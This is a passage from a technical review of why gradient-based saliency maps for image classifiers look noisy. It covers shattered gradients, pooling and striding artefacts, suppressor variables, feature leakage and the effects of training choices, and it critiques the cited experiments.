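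Now suppose that S is the sawtooth of pixel 1 plus the value of a second pixel, pixel 2. In the raw gradient map, pixel 1 is 1,024 times as bright as pixel 2, but neither pixel can change the score by more than 1. Turning pixel 1 from black to white doesn't change the score at all, while the same change to pixel 2 raises it by 1. The bright speck at pixel 1 is a gradient artefact, even though the derivative is correct. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function would round off the teeth, but their sides could be just as steep.

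The tent map is an extreme case of how deep networks generally reuse computation. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that each layer can map many different parts of its input to the same output, so later layers apply the same computation to all of them. The number of times a network can reuse a computation this way grows exponentially with its depth.

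### How many pieces do ordinary networks have?

The sawtooth requires carefully chosen weights, and there are good reasons to doubt that training finds similar ones. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures networks by the size of their weights instead of the number of their units. By that measure, the size of the sawtooth network grows exponentially with the number of copies, however deep the network is. The sawtooth is also easy to break. If we scale T down by any factor below 1/2, its output never reaches 1/2, where the tent folds, so further copies add no new peaks and only shrink the function.

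Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and the number of linear pieces fell sharply. They also found that an ordinary network with N units could in theory have as many as 2^N pieces along a line, but with random starting weights the average is only proportional to N. The intuition is that a unit adds a join between pieces wherever its input crosses the threshold that switches it on, and in a network with random weights this input doesn't oscillate enough to cross the threshold more than a few times.

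Training did not much change the number of pieces that a line through the space of images crosses. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. At the start, lines crossed about one piece per unit. The number dipped early in training and then recovered. The networks classified 95% to 98% of test digits correctly with far fewer pieces than the theoretical maximum.

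This makes the sawtooth a poor model of an ordinary network, but it doesn't make the gradient smooth. In the same experiments, the average distance from an input to the nearest join was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, or 0.002 to 0.008 for one network with 192 units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by one grey level moves an image by 0.004, which is about the average distance to the nearest join. Networks for photographs have far more units (the first layer of VGG16 alone has 3.2 million), so a visible change to a photograph probably crosses a great many joins.

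Each of those joins switches a single unit, so crossing most of them may hardly change the gradient if millions of other units stay the same. The number of pieces therefore matters less than how much the gradient differs between nearby pieces.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how similar gradients are at nearby inputs, using networks that map one number to another. Each hidden layer had 200 ReLU units with random weights. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, because units switch on or off one at a time as the input increases, and each switch adds or removes one random weight. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the derivative at one input gave almost no information about the derivative at the next.

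Counting paths shows why a ReLU network's gradients at two inputs become less correlated as the network gets deeper, if its weights are random. The network's derivative is a sum over all the paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is on, and zero otherwise. Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for any one input, and that a quarter are on for both of two inputs, as would happen if a separate coin toss set each unit for each input. If a path is active for the first input, each unit along it has a one in two chance of also being on for the second. After L layers, the two inputs therefore share only 1/2^L of their active paths. The paths they don't share add nothing to the correlation on average, because the weights are random, so the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L.

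Residual networks, or ResNets, have skip connections that add a layer's input to its output, so one route through each layer is always open. In the simplest case, the gradient has a variance of (1 + 1)^L and a covariance of (1 + 1/2)^L, so the correlation is (3/4)^L, which still declines exponentially with depth L. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, greatly slows this decline. Multiplying each layer's contribution by a small factor β before adding it to the skip connection slows the decline further.

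| Untrained network | Correlation after L layers | At 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2^L | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Residual, no batch normalization | (3/4)^L | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 1 | roughly 1/√L | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalization, β = 0.1 | roughly 10/√L | 0.7 |

The last two formulas are approximations, and the values beside them are those that Balduzzi and colleagues report.

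This result concerns untrained networks, although people who write about saliency maps often cite it to explain the noise. Balduzzi and colleagues were studying why very deep networks are hard to train, and they say that shattering should decrease during training. They also showed that random starting weights need not shatter the gradient. If each ReLU unit is paired with one that has the opposite input and the opposite outgoing weight, the pair computes W·ReLU(x) − W·ReLU(−x) = Wx, and the whole network starts out linear. Networks that started this way trained successfully at nearly 200 layers without skip connections.

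Another limitation is that the coin-toss assumption is reasonable for two unrelated photographs but not for two that look identical. Those switch on nearly the same units, so their gradients should be far more alike than 1/2^L suggests. Near-identical images are the ones that matter for a saliency map. The follow-up test on convolutional networks doesn't settle how similar their gradients are, because it compared the gradients of 256 different photographs from CIFAR-10. Groups of these photographs had visibly similar gradients in plain networks with two layers. The similarity was gone in plain networks with 50 layers but remained in residual networks.

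### Trained networks

There is less evidence from trained networks. Samek and colleagues gave VGG16 consecutive frames from a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score. They attribute this to shattering. But the barbell moves between frames, so a faithful map would change too, even if the score stayed the same.

Smilkov and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting one pixel's derivatives as the image changes imperceptibly, so nothing in the photograph moves. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, yet the derivatives varied widely. They argue that this is to be expected, because nothing in ordinary training encourages derivatives to change smoothly.

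"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" plots one pixel's derivatives as fractions of the largest entry in the gradient, so some of the fluctuation may come from changes in that entry and not from the pixel. Plotting the unscaled derivatives for a few hundred pixels, alongside the class score, would give much more convincing evidence that the gradient is jagged.

Both examples concern changes from one image to the next, but specks within a single map require the derivatives of neighbouring pixels to differ. If the derivatives for a whole patch of grass rose and fell together, the patch would flicker from image to image, but each map would look smooth.

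### Checkerboards from pooling and striding

Many convolutional networks contain layers that treat neighbouring pixels very differently. These networks shrink the image several times while computing the class score, and backpropagation expands the gradient again. Max-pooling, a common way to shrink the image, keeps only the largest value in each block of four. The derivative of a maximum is 1 for the largest value and 0 for the others, so the backward pass sends each block's entire gradient to one position. Average-pooling keeps the mean of the four values, so the backward pass gives each position a quarter of the gradient.

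Suppose four neighbouring 2×2 blocks each receive a gradient of 1. Max-pooling turns this into four 1s scattered among twelve 0s, and average-pooling turns it into sixteen values of 0.25. The scatter from max-pooling may mean very little. If the values in a block are 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the first gets all the gradient, but raising the second by 0.02 would move all of it to the second. The classifier that takes the maximum of the evidence from a gazelle's horns and legs has the same problem.

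Striding is another way to shrink an image. A convolution slides a small filter across the image, and with a stride of 2 it skips every second position. In one dimension, a filter three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 once. If all the filter weights and incoming gradients are 1, the backward pass gives pixels 2 to 6 the gradients 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions, the filter covers a pixel once, twice or four times depending on its row and column, which creates a regular grid pattern in the gradient.

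In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced these patterns through real networks. They used Fourier analysis, which breaks a picture down into waves from coarse to fine. Speckled maps are full of the fine waves, called high frequencies. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the high-frequency share of the gradient jumped wherever the network shrinks the image and stayed fairly level in between. The share was much lower in a version with average-pooling. Results were similar for VGG16. Reducing the stride of VGG16's max-pooling layers to 1, so that they no longer shrink the image, also reduced the high frequencies, although increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

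The most informative comparison is with an untrained ResNet50, which showed almost the same pattern. It had learned nothing about gazelles or grass, so its specks can't come from learned reliance on particular pixels. At least part of the noise in a trained ResNet50 probably has the same origin. This is direct evidence against reading every speck as sparse reliance, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a map should look like.

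It is less clear that max-pooling in particular is the cause. The paper's main text says that Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling in the ResNet50, but its appendix says that they also replaced the strided convolutions. If the appendix is right, either change could explain the improvement. Muzellec and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the network. Some high frequencies remained even with average-pooling, and they suggest that striding is the cause.

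### Can the fine detail be thrown away?

A checkerboard in the gradient is still part of a correct derivative. A pixel that a filter counts twice really does have more effect on the filter's output than one it counts once. To find out whether this matters for the class score, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict how the score would respond to a change ε in the image:

S(x + ε) ≈ S(x) + ε·∇S(x).

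Muzellec and colleagues made the prediction with the full gradient, then with gradients from which they had removed more and more of the high frequencies. Even heavy filtering hardly increased the error. Replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy of itself gave clearly larger errors. On ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the errors from zeros and from shuffling were about ten times those from the most heavily filtered gradient. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

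That conclusion depends on what ε was, which they don't specify. The term ε·∇S multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel and adds up the results, so the products of a coarse wave in one picture and a fine wave in the other cancel out. If ε was smooth, such as a slight brightening of the whole image, fine detail in the gradient could not have affected the prediction, however important it was. If ε was independent noise at each pixel, fine detail could have affected the prediction, and the result is strong evidence that it doesn't matter. The size of ε matters too, because a very small change would provide little evidence about what happens when pixels change visibly.

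Muzellec and colleagues propose a remedy, FORGrad, which removes the high frequencies from the gradient before making the map. This spatial filtering blurs a single gradient, while SmoothGrad averages several, and the two methods can be combined. They scored the maps on what they call faithfulness, by adding and deleting pixels in order of their ranking and tracking the network's confidence. The table gives average scores on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, where higher is better. VarGrad is like SmoothGrad but uses the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

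| Method | ResNet50, unfiltered | ResNet50, with FORGrad | Vision transformer, unfiltered | Vision transformer, with FORGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

RISE had the best score on ResNet50, 0.41. It doesn't use gradients, but covers random parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. RISE took 626 seconds to process 100 images, while the filtered raw gradient took less than one second.

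These gains are hard to interpret because Muzellec and colleagues tuned FORGrad on the same score they used to judge it. For each combination of network and method, they tried a range of cut-offs (the frequency above which the filter removes everything) and kept the one with the highest faithfulness score. They tuned on a separate set of 1,280 images, so the gains don't come from fitting the cut-off to the test images. But if the score is biased, this tuning favors cut-offs that benefit from the bias. The range also includes no filtering at all, so on the tuning images the filter can never score worse than the original.

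Muzellec and colleagues scored random maps to check for a bias toward smoothness. Smooth random blobs scored −0.02 and scattered random pixels 0.04, so smoothness alone doesn't raise the score. It might still raise the score of a map that happens to cover the object, which a randomly placed blob usually doesn't.

The raw gradient on ResNet50 did not improve on a measure the researchers had not used for tuning, going from 0.40 to 0.39. This measure uses random sets of pixels to test whether the pixels a map ranks highly are the ones whose removal lowers the network's score. The researchers reply that it gives higher scores to scattered maps, and the baselines support this, since scattered random pixels scored 0.31 and random blobs only 0.14. The gains on the main score also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. When random noise replaced them instead of a constant value, the raw gradient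 still gained about 0.1, but SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03.

Filtering also limits the detail a map can show. In the paper's illustration, the best cut-off for gradient times input is 10 cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, each wave is at least 22 pixels long, so no single pixel can stand out from its neighbours. The filtered map would be smooth even if the network relied on 50 scattered pixels.

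The filter improved the raw gradient much less on the vision transformer than on ResNet50. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's smoother gradients and its lack of pooling and striding. Cutting an image into patches is arguably a kind of striding, but each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so none is counted twice. SmoothGrad still gained 0.06 from filtering on the transformer, which max-pooling can't explain. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that the noise in transformers may have a different cause, and recommend examining the attention and normalization layers next.

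## Do saliency maps highlight pixels known to carry no information?

Saliency maps do highlight pixels that carry no information about the label. Researchers have shown this by adding such pixels to images, so there is no dispute about whether the pixels are informative, as there could be with the grass behind a gazelle. The highlighted specks aren't necessarily errors, because a network's score can depend on an uninformative pixel, and a map that highlights the pixel is then faithful to the network.

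### A random patch in the corner

Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a patch of 10 by 10 random pixels, then trained a small convolutional network on the altered images. Its test accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for the same design trained on intact images, so replacing the corner made little difference to accuracy. The raw gradient was still consistently non-zero in the patch across the test images.

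They ask readers to judge only an 8-by-8 area of the patch, because first-layer filters are three pixels wide and those near the patch's inner edges also cover some of the photograph. Every first-layer filter that touches the smaller area covers only random pixels, though later layers still combine the patch with the rest of the image.

The paper is unclear about whether the patch was the same in every image, which matters a good deal. Kim and colleagues first write that each pixel value was "randomly and uniformly sampled" between 0 and 1, which suggests fresh noise for each image. When they repeat the experiment to compare methods, they write, "We used the same patch for all images." Both passages fit if they drew one patch at random and pasted it into every image. This is the more likely reading because only the later passage addresses the question directly.

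The result is much less surprising if the patch is constant. Suppose a classifier's score includes the term v·p + b, where p is a patch pixel that equals 0.5 in every image. The term equals 1 whether v = 0 and b = 1, v = 2 and b = 0, or v = −10 and b = 6, so all three fit the training data equally well. But the derivative with respect to p is v, so the pixel could be black in the map or the brightest pixel in it. If the patch had varied, a nonzero v would have added random variation to the score, and training would have tended to shrink v. A bright patch would then show that the network had not learned to ignore uninformative pixels, even though training tended to reduce their influence.

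On either reading, a bright pixel need not have helped the network classify. This counts against the strongest version of the sparse reliance hypothesis, in which every speck marks a pixel central to the decision. It doesn't show that the map is wrong about how the network responds, because a network with v = −10 would change its score if the pixel changed. Drawing new patches for the test images and measuring how far the score moved would settle whether the network responds to them. Kim and colleagues warn that some of the noise in saliency maps may still correspond to relevant features.

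Smoothing did not remove all the highlighting from the patch. Kim and colleagues kept only the top 5% of values in each standard map and added up their absolute values inside the patch. Raw gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all put what the paper calls "non-trivial amounts" there. The patch covers 9.8% of the image, so a map with evenly scattered specks would have about 9.8% of its total brightness there. A share well below that would mean that the network had partly learned to ignore the corner.

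### Hiding features inside the network

To explain the bright patch, Kim and colleagues looked at what happens to irrelevant features inside a network. They took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten from each class, and outlined the object in each. They hid the outputs of units in the intermediate layers a few at a time, in random order, using either units over the object or units over the background. After each step, they measured the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. On average over 50 random orders, hiding object features changed this difference more than hiding background features did.

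Background features therefore mattered less to the decision, but pictures of the units' outputs suggest that the network still retained them about as readily as object features. Kim and colleagues left measuring this to future work, so this step of the argument depends on looking at a few pictures.

It is still plausible, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters across the whole image. A filter that responds to an edge on a gazelle's back also responds to an edge in the grass or in a random patch. In Kim and colleagues' small network, activations from the patch could pass through all four convolutional layers before reaching a layer with separate weights for the corner.

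They hypothesize that maps are noisy because such features get through and give irrelevant pixels a non-zero gradient. That gradient could still be too faint to see. Kim and colleagues suggest that the noise accumulates, with background gradients starting relatively small in the upper layers of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, and growing through repeated multiplication on the way down to the pixels. But the multiplication applies to the object's gradients too. If every layer doubled both, a background gradient one hundredth the size of the object's would stay at one hundredth. For the noise to become visible, the background gradients would have to grow faster than the object's, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why they would.

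### RectGrad

Kim and colleagues proposed a method called Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad, that removes irrelevant features during the backward pass. It starts with an ordinary forward pass, which gives each ReLU unit an output a. The backward pass then brings a gradient R to each unit from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes R on if a > 0 and otherwise replaces it with zero. RectGrad passes R on only if

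a · R > τ,

where τ is a threshold. The product a · R estimates how much the unit adds to the class score. RectGrad sets τ separately for each layer, at a chosen percentile of the products in that layer. Kim and colleagues mostly used the 98th percentile, which blocks all but the top 2% of units. Convolutions and other linear steps work as usual. At the end, RectGrad multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value and sets negative results to zero.

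They illustrate the rule with four units that feed directly into the score:

| Unit | Output a | Gradient R | a × R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

If only one unit may pass its gradient on, RectGrad selects unit 2, which adds the most to the score. Ranking by output would select unit 1, and ranking by gradient would select unit 4, which is off. Unit 3 has the largest effect of any unit, but RectGrad blocks it because the effect is negative, so the resulting map can't show evidence against the label. Kim and colleagues defend blocking such units by arguing that the class with the highest score wins, so the units that matter are those that raise the score.

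RectGrad and DeepLIFT, a method that measures changes from a reference image, both put little brightness in the random patch. RectGrad also did best in Kim and colleagues' pixel-removal tests, but the user chooses the percentile that determines how much background remains. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, percentiles between 80 and 90 left the butterfly along with flowers and grass that might have helped to identify it. Above 95, little remained except the spots on its wings. All these maps describe the same network, so a clean background in one is not evidence that the network ignored the background.

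### Pixels that help without being informative

Some pixels carry no information about the label and are still useful to the best possible classifier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explained this with recordings of brain activity. One channel picks up a signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as a heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance. The best classifier removes the disturbance by subtracting the second channel from the first.

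The same thing can happen with pixels. Suppose that haze brightens two pixels equally, by either 0.2 or 0.6, and that a gazelle, when present, brightens pixel 1 by a further 0.1. The four combinations of haze level and gazelle presence or absence are equally common.

| Gazelle | Haze | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 1 − pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
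| Yes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Pixel 2 has the same values with and without a gazelle, so a guess based on it alone is right half the time. A single cut-off on pixel 1 gets at most three of the four cases right, because haze can look like a gazelle. The difference between the pixels gets all four right. Statisticians use the term "suppressor" for a variable like pixel 2, which is unrelated to the answer but removes unwanted variation from another variable.

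The score is S = x₁ − x₂ and its gradient is (1, −1), so the two pixels are equally bright in a map of absolute values. That map is faithful because pixel 2 does affect the score. If a gazelle is present and we brighten pixel 2 by 0.1, the score falls from 0.1 to 0 and the label changes.

Averaging over noisy copies of the image cannot darken pixel 2. SmoothGrad adds noise εₖ to copy k and averages the gradients of n copies:

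(1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ) = (1/n) Σₖ (1, −1) = (1, −1).

The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the noise has no effect, whatever its level and however many copies we use.

A suppressor can even be the brightest pixel in the map. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second only 0.04. The best linear combination has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

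### Suppressors beyond linear classifiers

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, constructed an example in which the score is not linear. Two independent signals s₁ and s₂ and a disturbance d produce three inputs:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The label depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The score S = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) removes the disturbance and equals s₁s₂, which is positive exactly when the signs match. Its gradient is

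(x₂ + x₃, x₁ − x₃, x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃) = (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂).

If s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 1, 2), and the suppressor x₃ is twice as bright as either of the others. SmoothGrad doesn't help either, because each entry of the gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs and zero-mean noise cancels out over many copies.

Methods that remove suppressors use the training data as well as the network. For linear classifiers, Haufe and colleagues replace each weight with the covariance between that input and the classifier's score across the data. In the haze example, pixel 2 varies only with the haze and the score varies only with the gazelle, so their covariance is zero and pixel 2 turns black. Gjølbye and colleagues extend this to non-linear networks by computing the covariance among examples similar to the image being explained. Such a map shows where the signal is, but it no longer shows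 that changing pixel 2 would change the label.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses how a range of methods handle a two-input problem of this kind. Integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one image, both assign importance to the suppressor. Pixel flipping, a pixel-removal test, does too, because the classifier makes larger errors without the suppressor. A removal test would therefore give a higher score to a map that highlights the suppressor, which is reasonable if the test is meant to measure what the classifier uses.

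Wilming and colleagues regard it as a fault, because they define an important input as one with a statistical association with the label. This definition works for their linear problem but causes a problem in Gjølbye and colleagues' example. There, x₁ alone does not predict the label either, because s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever s₁ is. The same is true of x₂. If we judge inputs one at a time, all three count as unimportant, including the two that contain the signals. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear problems need further work and a clearer definition of importance.

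Nobody knows how much of the noise in maps of real photographs comes from suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many methods failed to reject suppressors in simulations, but that the effect in practice is hard to estimate. There is reason to expect some effect. In one set of artificial images used by Gjølbye and colleagues, a simple shape sits on a background of spatially smoothed noise, so the noise beside the shape resembles the noise on top of it. A network can use the nearby background to estimate the noise and subtract it. Light and haze also vary smoothly across photographs, so a classifier might use background such as grass in the same way. This would explain bright patches of background more easily than isolated specks.

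### A digit that could have been elsewhere

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed a dataset called BlockMNIST in which they knew which part of each image carried information about the label. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains a square with diagonal lines, which appears in every image and so carries no information about the label.

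A ResNet18 and a simpler, fully connected network both reached 99.99% test accuracy. Setting every pixel in the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. The raw gradient maps nevertheless highlighted the null block as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues then trained new networks on images in which the digit was always on top. The maps now highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. The null block was the same as before, so its lines and corners can't have made it bright. The difference was that a digit could no longer appear there. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage: the gradient highlights where the informative features are in this image and also in other images.

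To see how this happens in a smaller version, suppose each image has ten pixels. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the label, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five pixels classifies every image correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of those five pixels and 0 for the rest, so the map doesn't show which of the five holds the signal. The four empty pixels among them are bright because a signal there would have changed the score. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can learn the same kind of solution, even though it is flexible enough to single out the right pixel. In their experiments, a network with 10,000 hidden units weighted all five equally.

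The map correctly shows that the score is sensitive to these pixels, but a viewer could easily conclude that the square in the null block had influenced the decision. Shah and colleagues write that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight but is misleading when people want to know which parts of the given image mattered.

SmoothGrad also showed feature leakage, at noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In the ten-pixel example, averaging the noisy copies doesn't remove the leakage because the sum responds to an empty pixel in the same way in every copy. Feature leakage can therefore be a stable property of the network, unlike the rapid fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues proposed as the cause of noise in saliency maps.

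The null block may also have influenced the network's output more than Shah and colleagues allow. They report that the predicted labels stayed the same without it, but a saliency map describes the class score, which can change a lot while the label stays the same. Occlusion maps, made by covering small squares of the image and measuring the change in the network's output, also highlighted the null block. This suggests that its contents affected the output.

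Their experiments also give evidence on whether the noise is left over from the random starting weights. On four standard datasets, the gradients were at least ten times as large after training as before, and the two sets were uncorrelated. This is compatible with Muzellec and colleagues' finding that trained and untrained networks have similarly fine-grained maps, because maps can stay equally fine-grained while individual pixels change.

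### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training uses images with small perturbations chosen to cause errors, so that the network learns to resist such perturbations. Shah and colleagues found that it removed the leakage. Adversarially trained networks also reached 99.99% accuracy on BlockMNIST, but their gradient maps highlighted only the digit.

The ten-pixel example suggests why. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.35 can lower the sum of five pixels by 1.75, which turns a score of 1 into −0.75. A resistant classifier could ignore any value between −0.35 and 0.35 and count only the amount beyond that range. The same attack then reduces the signal pixel from 1 to 0.65, which still adds 0.30 to the score, while the four empty pixels add nothing. The gradient of this classifier is 1 at the signal pixel and zero at the empty ones. When Shah and colleagues trained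 a network to resist changes of this size, its map did single out the signal pixel.

For real photographs, they ranked each image's pixels by the size of the raw gradient. They trained some new networks on images that kept only the top k% of pixels and others on images that kept only the bottom k%, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. The difference should be positive if pixels with larger gradients are more informative. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful to a new network than those with the smallest.

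Results for other standard networks were mixed. A fully connected network gave positive differences on photographs of house numbers but did no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing. Three other convolutional networks gave differences of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points when k was 20%. With adversarial training, the difference for those three rose to about 15 points. For the main networks, adversarial training gave a positive difference at every k below 100%.

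Part of this advantage may come from the shape of the masks. A new network can learn to infer the label from the positions of the remaining pixels, as Jethani and colleagues warned. The brightest pixels in an adversarially trained network's map tend to trace the object, so their positions alone could reveal what it is. The test also measures how informative the pixels are to a new network, not whether the original network used them.

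### Irrelevant to the label or unused by the network

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, varied how informative a feature was without changing its appearance. The feature was a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs, and they trained convolutional networks under three conditions. In the first, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a clue to the label. In the second, it was on half of each. In the third, the training images had no watermark.

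They measured performance by the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat:

| Training images | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: watermark on half of each | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92% | 79% | 86% |
| Watermark on half of each | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| No watermark | 85% | 87% | 90% |

Networks that had learned to use the watermark as a clue did much worse when it no longer indicated the class, so they clearly relied on it. Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class were hardly affected by where it appeared. Yet saliency maps highlighted the watermark in all three conditions. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how bright the watermarked area was relative to the whole map, while whether it had been a clue during training explained at most 3%.

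This is a serious failure for anyone who hopes to use a map to detect a model's reliance on a watermark, but Clark and colleagues tested neither raw gradients nor SmoothGrad. Most of their five methods, including integrated gradients, multiply by pixel values or by differences from a reference, which copies image structure into the map. The watermark was much less prominent in the maps when they stored bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, as we would expect from such copying.

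The watermark also sometimes affected the networks' outputs when it carried no information about the class. Networks trained without it scored 90% on clean images but 87% when it appeared on half the cat images and half the dog images. A faithful map should therefore give the watermark some brightness.

Labelled images are enough to test whether a pixel is irrelevant to the label, without any network. Testing whether a network uses the pixel requires changing it by a stated amount and measuring the score. Someone who wants to learn from a classifier which features of a tissue sample go with a good prognosis needs to know which pixels are relevant to the label. Highlighting a suppressor would mislead them because, as *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out, changing a suppressor can alter the network's output without altering anything about the patient. Someone checking whether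 the classifier is safe to use needs to know which pixels the network uses. If a slightly darker stain in an empty part of the slide would reverse the predicted prognosis, the map should show it.

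## Does the noise change when the network is trained differently?

Yes, networks trained to resist small perturbations have much cleaner raw gradient maps than ordinary networks. A small network with a smooth function in place of ReLU also had a much cleaner map. The method is the same in every case, so the network must contribute to the noise, which can't come only from taking a derivative. It is less clear whether a network with a cleaner map relies on different pixels or computes a smoother function of the same ones.

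### A different random start

The smallest change to a network is a new random start. As the first section described, Woerl and colleagues trained 30 copies of a network in this way and found that the maps varied around their average by more than the size of the average. Write μ for the average map, σ for the spread at each pixel, and s for the ratio ‖μ‖/‖σ‖. The squared size of one network's map is on average ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², so the share that all the copies have in common is

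‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) = s² / (1 + s²).

For ResNet18 on Imagenette, s is 0.59 and about 26% of the map is common across training runs. For the deeper ResNet101, s is 0.44 and the common share is about 16%.

Averaging the maps of n networks divides the squared spread by n. With 30 copies of ResNet18, the share common to all copies rises from 26% to about 91%. Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging to anyone who wants to learn about the data, but they warn that the average map still misses saturated features and depends on the copies' shared design. It is also a poor guide to any single network. If one copy in 30 relied on a watermark, the average map would show the watermark at a thirtieth of its strength.

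Averaging over noisy copies of the image cannot replace averaging over networks. The table gives s for several kinds of map. GradCAM computes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels, so its map is coarse.

| Images | Network | Raw gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
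| CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 1.37 |
| Imagenette | VGG19 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.37 |
| Imagenette | ResNet18 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 2.36 |
| Imagenette | ResNet101 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 3.17 |

Woerl and colleagues appear to have applied SmoothGrad to integrated gradients, so the fifth column should be compared with the fourth. SmoothGrad raised the ratio a little on CIFAR-10 and lowered it a little on Imagenette. These small differences mean little because the SmoothGrad figures come from only 50 images per collection, but smoothing never made the common part of the map as large as the spread.

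The design of the network had a larger effect. The researchers trained 20 copies of each of many simple convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Wider layers made the copies more alike, and extra layers made them less alike. Similarity fell most when ReLU or max-pooling was added to a network without either. This fits the account of jagged gradients in ReLU networks, but the sharp corner of the ReLU function may not be the cause. The VGG19 networks for Imagenette used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and their maps varied about as much as those of ResNet18. This is a weak test because the researchers don't report results for VGG19 with ordinary ReLU on the same images.

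The training procedure mattered too. Thirty copies of ResNet18 trained with a slower, more traditional optimiser had a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.59 in the main result. Woerl and colleagues call these results similar, but the difference is larger than the one they found between random and fixed starting weights.

These results don't show what varies from network to network. Thirty networks might rely on 30 different sets of pixels, or they might respond in much the same way to visible changes and differ only in the fine texture of their gradients. Carter and colleagues found pixel subsets that also failed to transfer from one ResNet18 to another, and either explanation could account for that too.

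### A smoother activation function

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function is a more direct test of whether jagged gradients cause the specks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, used

softplus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx)).

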